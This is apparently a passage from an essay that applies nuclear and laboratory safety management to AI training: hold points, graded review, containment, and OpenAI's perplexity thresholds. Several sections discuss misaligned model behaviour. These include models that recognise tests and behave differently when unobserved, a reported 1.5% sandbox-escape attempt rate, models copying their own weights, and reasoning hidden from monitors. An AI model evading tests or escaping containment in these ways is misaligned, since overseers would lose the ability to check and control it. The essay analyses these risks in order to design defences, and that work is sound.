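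None of these signs proves that a system is failing. If a company has never stopped a run, the reason may be that its runs are well planned or that its engineers are afraid to stop them. The assessor can find out which by talking to several engineers in private. She might ask when they last considered stopping a run, what they did, and how their manager reacted.

The person checking the system should also find out whether anyone's pay depends on incident numbers. TECH-36 warned DOE to watch for workers who hid injuries for fear of retaliation, and for managers who downgraded incidents to protect their performance incentives. An AI company that rewards teams for having few incidents may get fewer reports without having fewer incidents. It would do better to reward prompt reporting and repairs that pass an independent test.

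## Where research-driven training resists the cycle

A developer whose records satisfy an assessor could still doubt that DOE's cycle suits its work. The cycle depends on people being able to describe a job and its hazards before they start. But AI researchers often train a model to find out what it can do, and many would rather build it, watch for problems and fix them than plan at length for problems they cannot foresee.

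### Early practices or slow planning

Karnofsky, a writer on AI risk who later joined Anthropic, argues in *Developing AI Risk Management With the Same Ambition and Urgency* (2024) that developers should treat their safety practices like early software, adopting a rough version, seeing what goes wrong and revising it. Other industries may have needed decades to develop mature risk management, and their problem was narrower. Risk analysts at nuclear plants concentrate on accidents that could damage the reactor core, whereas AI might contribute to cyberattacks, biological weapons or a loss of human control. He opposes both halting AI development and delaying regulation until risk management matures, because that could take a long time. He suggests that critics should focus less on missing rigour and more on how often companies revise their frameworks and whether they resolve open questions.

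In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, OpenAI made a similar case for releasing models early. The company said it wanted to deploy less powerful versions first and learn from them, so that it would face fewer situations where it had only one chance to get things right.

David Robinson, who oversaw the safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches, came to the opposite conclusion. He resigned and published an essay in *The Atlantic* in October 2026. He accepts that the company "has thrived by trial and error" (Deccan Chronicle, *OpenAI Employee Quits With Call for Nuclear-Level Safeguards*, 2026), but he thinks this approach "guarantees periodic failures" (Asianet Newsable, *OpenAI Safety Lead Quits, Warns Company's Culture Is ‘Broken’*) and that the failures become more dangerous as models improve. He wants AI companies to work more like nuclear plants or busy airports, with redundant safeguards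 and "careful, time-consuming planning" (Engadget, *Former OpenAI employee says AI should be regulated like nuclear power plants*).

Mint's *‘No place to grow artificial minds’* reproduces Robinson's two demands: companies should draw more on the safety expertise of other fields, and nobody should build significantly more capable systems until new science can ensure that models make safe choices when unobserved. 华尔街见闻's *OpenAI「12朝元老」辞职死谏*, a Chinese retelling of his essay, adds that in three and a half years he never, to his knowledge, met a colleague who had practical experience keeping aircraft or reactors safe. OpenAI replied that it pauses training or holds back models when it needs to slow down. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, the company also claims to have redundancy already, listing layered safeguards alongside learning from deployment.

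Karnofsky wants companies to write and revise their rules quickly, while Robinson wants them to do hazardous work slowly. A company could do both, for example by revising its procedures every month and taking a year over a large training run. The two aims conflict when a company can discover that a rule is inadequate only by letting something go wrong.

Events since 2024 have exposed weaknesses in both arguments. Companies have revised their frameworks often, but the number of revisions is a poor measure of safety because a revision can loosen a rule, as Anthropic's did when it withdrew its pledge to pause. Robinson's comparison is too favorable to the older industries, which learned much of what they know from accidents, and careful planning cannot supply knowledge that nobody has yet.

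### Abilities that appear during training

A training team cannot look up its next model's capabilities the way a chemist can look up the boiling point of toluene before heating it. A hazard analysis written before training may therefore leave out the most important hazard.

OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, an essay by its chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, gives unusually direct evidence of this. Pachocki tracks **log-perplexity**, a model's average error in predicting the next token of text it has not seen before, so lower is better. If the logarithms are natural, as is usual, a model's typical probability for the correct token is *e* to the power of minus the log-perplexity, which is about 37% at a log-perplexity of 0.99.

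| Model | Log-perplexity | Typical probability for the correct token | Abilities that OpenAI saw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | About 0.99 | 37% | Fluent conversation |
| GPT-4 | About 0.91 | 40% | Productive step-by-step reasoning |
| A later model that OpenAI tried on open problems in mathematics | About 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking results |
| Future models | 0.68 to 0.70 | 50% to 51% | Unknown |

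The score improved by only a few percentage points at a time, but the abilities that came with each gain were very different. Pachocki says it was not at all clear beforehand which abilities would appear at which score. He expects more transformative abilities in the last range, but doesn't know what they will be and thinks OpenAI may not be testing for them. If he is right, a safety team could not work out which tests to run even from a perfect forecast of the score.

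A hazard analysis has to cover the range of results that the work could plausibly produce, but it does not have to predict which one will occur. The team has to stop before the work goes beyond that range. The team can find other hazards, such as an open network connection, before training starts.

### How laboratories plan open-ended research

DOE's laboratories face a milder version of the same problem. Berkeley Lab's *Integrated Safety Management Plan* lists research and development among the hazardous work that the system must cover. Managers must specify the scope, hazards and controls before authorising any work, but nobody has to specify the scientific result. Managers must also name an activity lead with the expertise, time and authority to oversee the work.

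Laboratories make this bearable for researchers in three ways. The first is **graded review**, which applies the graded approach to approvals by sending only dangerous or unfamiliar experiments to specialists and senior managers. LBNL calls this principle tailoring, which lets the people closest to a task take responsibility for planning and performing it.

Laboratories also set **limits for a family of experiments**. At a particle accelerator, for example, DOE approves a safety envelope that may cover the beam's energy and intensity, the shielding, and the interlocks that cut the beam if someone opens a door. Visiting scientists can then study thousands of samples without asking DOE to approve the accelerator again. Local staff still check each experiment for its own hazards, such as a toxic sample.

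Finally, a work plan can include **hold points**, steps where work stops until a named person has checked a stated condition and released the work.

Critical experiments in nuclear physics show how hold points help when the outcome is uncertain. Physicists want to know how much uranium, in a certain arrangement, will sustain a chain reaction. They add the uranium in steps and count neutrons after each one. The count rises steeply near the critical mass, so they divide the starting count by the new count. That ratio falls towards zero as the arrangement approaches criticality, and a straight line through the last two points gives a forecast of where it will get there. A common rule is to add no more than half the remaining amount. Here is an invented example, whose first forecast comes from a calculation:

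| Uranium in place | Neutrons counted per second | Starting count ÷ new count | Forecast critical mass | Largest next step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 kg | 100 | 1.00 | 40 kg | 20 kg |
| 20 kg | 200 | 0.50 | 40 kg | 10 kg |
| 30 kg | 400 | 0.25 | 40 kg | 5 kg |
| 35 kg | 1,000 | 0.10 | 38.3 kg | 1.7 kg |

The measurement at 35 kg corrects the forecast. Someone who had trusted the original calculation and added another 4 kg would have exceeded the critical mass.

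Physicists were once less careful. In 1946 Louis Slotin was lowering a reflector over a plutonium core by hand at Los Alamos when his screwdriver slipped. He died of radiation exposure nine days later, and the laboratory began running such experiments by remote control. Hold points set when staff must stop, but staff also need protection if a step goes wrong before they reach the next one.

These methods have a mixed record in practice. After ten years of Integrated Safety Management, the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board found weaknesses in research work.

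### A training run in four stages

An AI developer can apply the same three devices to a larger version of the specimen run, one that uses 20 million chip-hours instead of 2 million. Under graded review, the plan goes to the company's senior leaders because nobody at the company has trained a model with tools for this long. The standing limits for small experiments do not cover the run, so the team writes a new hazard analysis that covers hacking scores up to 60%. The run halts automatically if the score reaches 50%.

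The plan has hold points at 2, 5 and 10 million chip-hours. At each one, the team saves a checkpoint, closes every sandbox and tests the model on isolated machines. The team has already written down a forecast for each score, based on results from smaller runs. Only the head of security, who does not work for the run owner, can release the next stage. All the figures are invented.

| Chip-hours used | Forecast hacking score | Measured score | Decision |
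|---|---|---|---|
| 2 million | 24% to 30% | 28% | Continue |
| 5 million | 29% to 36% | 34% | Continue |
| 10 million | 35% to 42% | 47% | Stay on hold |
| 20 million | 40% to 49% | | Not yet authorised |

At 10 million chip-hours the score is still below the automatic halt, but the forecast was wrong, so the team no longer has good reason to trust its prediction for the final stage. The score rose by 13 points as the compute doubled from 5 to 10 million chip-hours. If the next doubling added another 13 points, the run would reach the 50% halt after about 1.7 million more chip-hours, and the finished model would score 60%, the limit of what the hazard analysis covers. The team could strengthen the containment and repeat the hazard analysis, remove the tasks that seem to teach hacking, or end the run and keep the current checkpoint.

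The training takes about 42 days on 20,000 chips. If each of the three holds lasts two days, they add six days, or about 14%. Other teams can use the chips during the holds, so the holds delay training but waste little computing power.

The comparison with uranium is limited because physicists have a theory of why the neutron count rises, and nobody has a comparable theory for a model's abilities. Physicists can tell from their measurements when they are approaching the critical mass, but a model's score can jump without warning between two hold points. The run therefore still needs tests every three days. Containment during each stage also has to suit the most capable model that the stage could plausibly produce, because tests at a hold point detect a new ability only after the model has acquired it.

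Testers could also miss an ability that is still latent. OpenAI describes pretraining as creating latent abilities that later techniques bring out. GPT-4 could already reason productively in steps, and researchers built much stronger reasoning models by training for that skill. At each hold point, staff should therefore give an isolated copy of the model some extra training on dangerous tasks to find out what a later team might bring out. They should also give experts a day or two to look for skills that aren't on the list.

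With these additions, the objection holds against a single hazard analysis at the start of a training run, but not against a cycle repeated during the run. The cycle can still miss an ability that appears suddenly and that no test covers, so the company has to rely on containment in that case.

### Too many experiments to review

Large training runs are few enough to review individually, but researchers also launch many small ones, often several a day, to compare data or settings. If every experiment had to wait for a committee, most would never happen, and staff would have a strong reason to avoid review.

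Graded review and limits for families of experiments work well here. Suppose a company starts 3,000 experiments a month. If an expert spent an hour reviewing each one, the company would need about 20 reviewers working 150 hours a month each. Suppose it instead sets standing limits for small runs: no network access, no tools outside a sandbox, no more than 20,000 chip-hours, and no starting checkpoint above a certain hacking score. Automated checks show that 95% of the experiments comply.

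| Group | Experiments a month | Review time each | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Within the limits | 2,850 | None | 0 hours |
| Random sample of these | 57 | 30 minutes | 28.5 hours |
| Slightly outside | 135 | 30 minutes | 67.5 hours |
| Unfamiliar or hazardous | 15 | 8 hours | 120 hours |

The total is 216 hours, which takes about one and a half reviewers instead of 20. The reviewers also spend a full day on each of the fifteen unusual experiments, which they would not do if they had to read everything.

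The limits have to apply to each family of experiments as well as to each experiment. Otherwise, a researcher could run ten experiments of 19,000 chip-hours in a row, each starting from the previous one's checkpoint. Each run would meet the limit, but together they would add up to 190,000 chip-hours of unreviewed training. The software should therefore count all training since the last checkpoint that reviewers analysed. It should also cap the number of experiments that share a service, since OpenAI's agents were able to cooperate through one.

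*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* separates questions that lack a scientific answer from problems where companies have not applied methods that experts already accept. The number of experiments is mostly a problem of the second kind, and it is the weakest objection to the cycle. Checking permissions is tedious, but software engineers already know how to automate it.

### A model that notices the test

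A model may behave well because it has recognised a test and then act differently in real use, whereas toluene burns the same way whether or not an inspector is in the room. Most methods of hazard analysis do not consider hazards that respond to the controls placed on them.

Suppose a model would misbehave in 5% of tasks when it thinks nobody is checking. If staff run 100 tests that it cannot recognise, the chance of seeing no failures is only 0.6% (0.95 to the power of 100). If it recognises 90 of the tests and behaves perfectly in those, the chance rises to about 60% (0.95 to the power of 10). Staff would report "100 tests, no failures" in both cases, but the second result would be almost worthless as evidence.

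The problem will probably get worse. OpenAI expects models to become more aware of evaluations and training, and the main methods of checking their alignment to degrade further. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, warned that monitoring a model's written reasoning may work less well as advanced models do more of their computation without showing it, according to Business Today's *Sam Altman warns of AI takeover*.

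Safety engineers have less experience with this kind of hazard than security staff. Security staff at nuclear weapons sites have long had to consider employees who understand the safeguards and might try to defeat them. One of their precautions is the two-person rule, which prevents anyone from being alone with certain materials. The rule does not require security staff to know which employees are trustworthy.

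An AI developer can similarly favour controls that work whatever the model intends. A model cannot restore a connection that engineers have physically removed, however well it behaves on a test. For each piece of evidence in a safety case, reviewers can ask whether it would look the same if the model had recognised the test. A count of blocked connections might pass this check if the model cannot alter the counter, but a record of polite behaviour would not. At a hold point, the head of security could accept good behaviour as a reason to look for problems elsewhere, but not as a reason to loosen the sandbox.

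That reply works best during training, when the model needs little access. Once employees use the model, the company depends much more on alignment, and no sandbox can compensate for doubts about it. Robinson is right to call for new science here, since managers can use the cycle to discover that their evidence is too weak but not to produce better evidence.

### Severe harm without a failure rate

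An airline can estimate how often an engine fails by counting failures, but nobody can estimate the frequency of an AI catastrophe that way. Karnofsky observes that there are no past cases of the most serious AI-assisted attacks to study and no statistics from which to estimate how often they would happen.

Successful runs would accumulate too slowly to show that the risk of a catastrophe is very low. To show with 95% confidence that the chance is below one in 100,000 per run, a company would need about 300,000 runs with similar models and no catastrophe, and it would have replaced those models many times before finishing.

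But the cycle can work without such numbers. The first large American nuclear power station opened in 1957, and the first full study of the probability of reactor accidents appeared in 1975. In between, regulators relied mainly on several layers of protection, wide safety margins, and a set of serious accidents that every design had to withstand. An AI developer can likewise choose a few severe scenarios, such as a model trying to copy its own weights to an outside server, and require its controls to stop them even when there is no agreement on how likely they are.

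It can also count the events that would come before a catastrophe. Asianet Newsable reports that Anthropic's Opus 5.5 model tried to escape a sandbox in 1.5% of test runs. If containment stopped 999 of every 1,000 attempts, about 15 runs in a million would end in an escape (0.015 × 0.001). If it stopped only 99 of every 100, about 150 would. These numbers don't measure how often an escape would lead to severe harm, and tests designed to tempt a model are a poor guide to ordinary work. But the better containment would cut escapes to a tenth, which is enough to choose between two controls.

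Hazard analysis is still worth doing without failure rates, because it is mostly about how harm could happen and what would stop it. But without those rates, there is good reason to distrust anyone who offers a precise probability of catastrophe.

### Steps that nobody can undo

Feedback works when the people who receive it can still act on it. A company cannot recall published weights, and anyone who has them can remove the safeguards. The same problem would arise if someone stole the weights or a model copied itself elsewhere, even though the company never decided to release them.

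This is also Robinson's main objection to learning by trial and error. In Tom's Hardware's *Former OpenAI safety employee says company’s safety culture is broken*, he argues that an irreversible loss of control would do much more harm than any single meltdown. 华尔街见闻 reports that Robinson cites Paul Christiano, a researcher who joined the OpenAI Foundation's board in September 2026 and who sees a significant risk that AI's rapid acceleration will lead to such a loss of control very soon.

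The cycle has always applied to irreversible work too. Staff at the Pantex plant can't wait for an accidental detonation to improve their procedure for dismantling nuclear weapons, so they try to get feedback from drills, mock-ups and smaller failures. A developer can do something similar by putting the irreversible step last. It might use a model internally, then offer it to a few customers, then to the public as a service, and only then consider releasing the weights.

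Suppose there is a 5% chance that a model has a serious flaw, and that six months of public use would reveal four out of five such flaws. If six months pass without revealing one, the chance that the model has a serious flaw falls to about 1% (0.01 ÷ 0.96). The company learns this while it can still withdraw the service. But some dangers appear only when people have the weights, so staff should also spend weeks attacking the model as an outsider would, by removing its safeguards and training it further on harmful tasks.

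OpenAI's original argument for gradual deployment makes sense when the company can learn from early versions while mistakes are still small. It is weak when even an early version could do lasting damage. Robinson's standard is better for a step that nobody can undo, because it requires the people in charge to have evidence that the worst plausible outcome is acceptable before taking it. The cycle can include that rule in its authorisation stage, but its feedback stage offers no protection in such cases.

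### Stopping alone

Even a company that accepts all this may worry that a rival will overtake it while it waits, which is reasonable given what OpenAI has said about the downsides of its September pause. In *People must remain in control of the future*, published on 30 November 2026, OpenAI also says that it increasingly makes important safety decisions without knowing whether other laboratories follow comparable standards. Business Today reports that OpenAI also paused a quarter of its production engineering projects during a security effort.

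How far a developer falls behind depends heavily on how long it stops. If the length of task that models can handle doubles every four months, a single six-day delay leaves a developer about 3% behind where it would have been, and a six-month pause leaves it behind by a factor of 2.8. Repeated delays add up. If hold points made every run 14% longer and slowed progress by the same proportion, the doubling time would rise from 4 months to about 4.6. After a year, the company's models would handle tasks about six times as long as before, instead of eight times. The real difference would be smaller because researchers can plan the next run during a hold.

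A developer can therefore adopt most of the cycle without giving up its place among the leaders. Writing a scope statement, testing a sandbox and stopping a run for two days delay training far less than an accident that shuts it all down for 11 days. A pause of many months might be necessary if a model exceeded a limit and nobody knew how to make it safe. The competitive objection to such a pause is much stronger, and one company's safety management system cannot resolve it.

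Not everyone thinks companies should coordinate on speed. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia's Jensen Huang called Dario Amodei's worries a "distraction". Huang said that laboratories running unsafe experiments should shut down, and pointed to the civil and criminal liability they might face. The threat of a lawsuit may well make managers more careful, but it would do little to prevent a catastrophe too large for the company to pay for.

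### OpenAI's proposal for shared thresholds

OpenAI proposes that developers address the competitive problem by accepting the same limits. Its *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) suggested that leading developers might agree to cap the yearly growth of AI capability and that an international body could inspect the most powerful projects. The November 2026 proposal replaces the yearly cap with thresholds and has two principles.

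The first principle is the adjustable limit on how intelligent AI may become relative to people. OpenAI argues that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. The limit could rise as people become more capable. The second principle is that developers should have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before moving past each threshold. OpenAI wants the test for the first threshold to concentrate on monitorability, since more capable models have become harder to monitor. Pachocki's earlier essay gives a successor to the monitors that read a model's written reasoning as an example of what might be enough.

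Each threshold would in effect be a hold point for the whole industry, so a company that stopped there would know that its rivals had to stop too. But the proposal does not yet include what a hold point needs to work. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Pitches Perplexity Score to Set AI Safety Limits* notes that Pachocki set no first limit and no date. Neither document names anyone who would check the evidence and let a company continue. Sam Altman called the proposal "a high-level idea" whose details would matter a lot, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026).

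OpenAI would base the thresholds on perplexity and other evaluations. Perplexity measures a model's general quality without anyone having to guess which ability will appear next, but it has several weaknesses, most of which OpenAI acknowledges.

One weakness of using perplexity to set a limit is that it measures little besides pretraining. Teaching a model to reason step by step greatly increases its abilities without improving its perplexity. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2 had similar scores despite being almost three years apart. A limit based on perplexity alone would have missed almost all of the progress between those two models, and a company that reached the limit could keep improving its models through reinforcement learning.

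Scores from different companies are also hard to compare because each company divides text into tokens in its own way. Suppose one model scores 0.80 with tokens that average 4 bytes, and another scores 0.90 with tokens that average 5 bytes. The second model is better despite its higher score, because its error is 0.26 bits per byte and the first model's is 0.29. These figures are each score divided by 0.693 times the average token length in bytes. Microsoft's AI chief, Mustafa Suleyman, suggested reporting scores in bits per byte. Microsoft's published score of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model is directly comparable only because the company used OpenAI's test data and the same tokens.

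The thresholds would also have to get closer together as models improved, because equal steps in perplexity would allow larger and larger jumps in ability. Some of the text is inherently unpredictable, so there is a floor that no model can get below, and nobody knows where it is. If the floor were 0.60, a model that improved from 0.80 to 0.70 would remove half of its avoidable error, and going from 0.70 to 0.65 would remove half of what was left.

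Microsoft joined in, but thezvi reports that Anthropic had not published its own scores, possibly because of legal restrictions that apply until 14 December, following its stock market flotation. PYMNTS notes that Google DeepMind researchers object that a low score does not prove a model is accurate. An agreement is still possible. Until there is one, a safety manager can set her own hold points, publish the conditions for passing them and invite rivals to adopt the same ones, so that any later agreement starts from limits at least one company has already tried.
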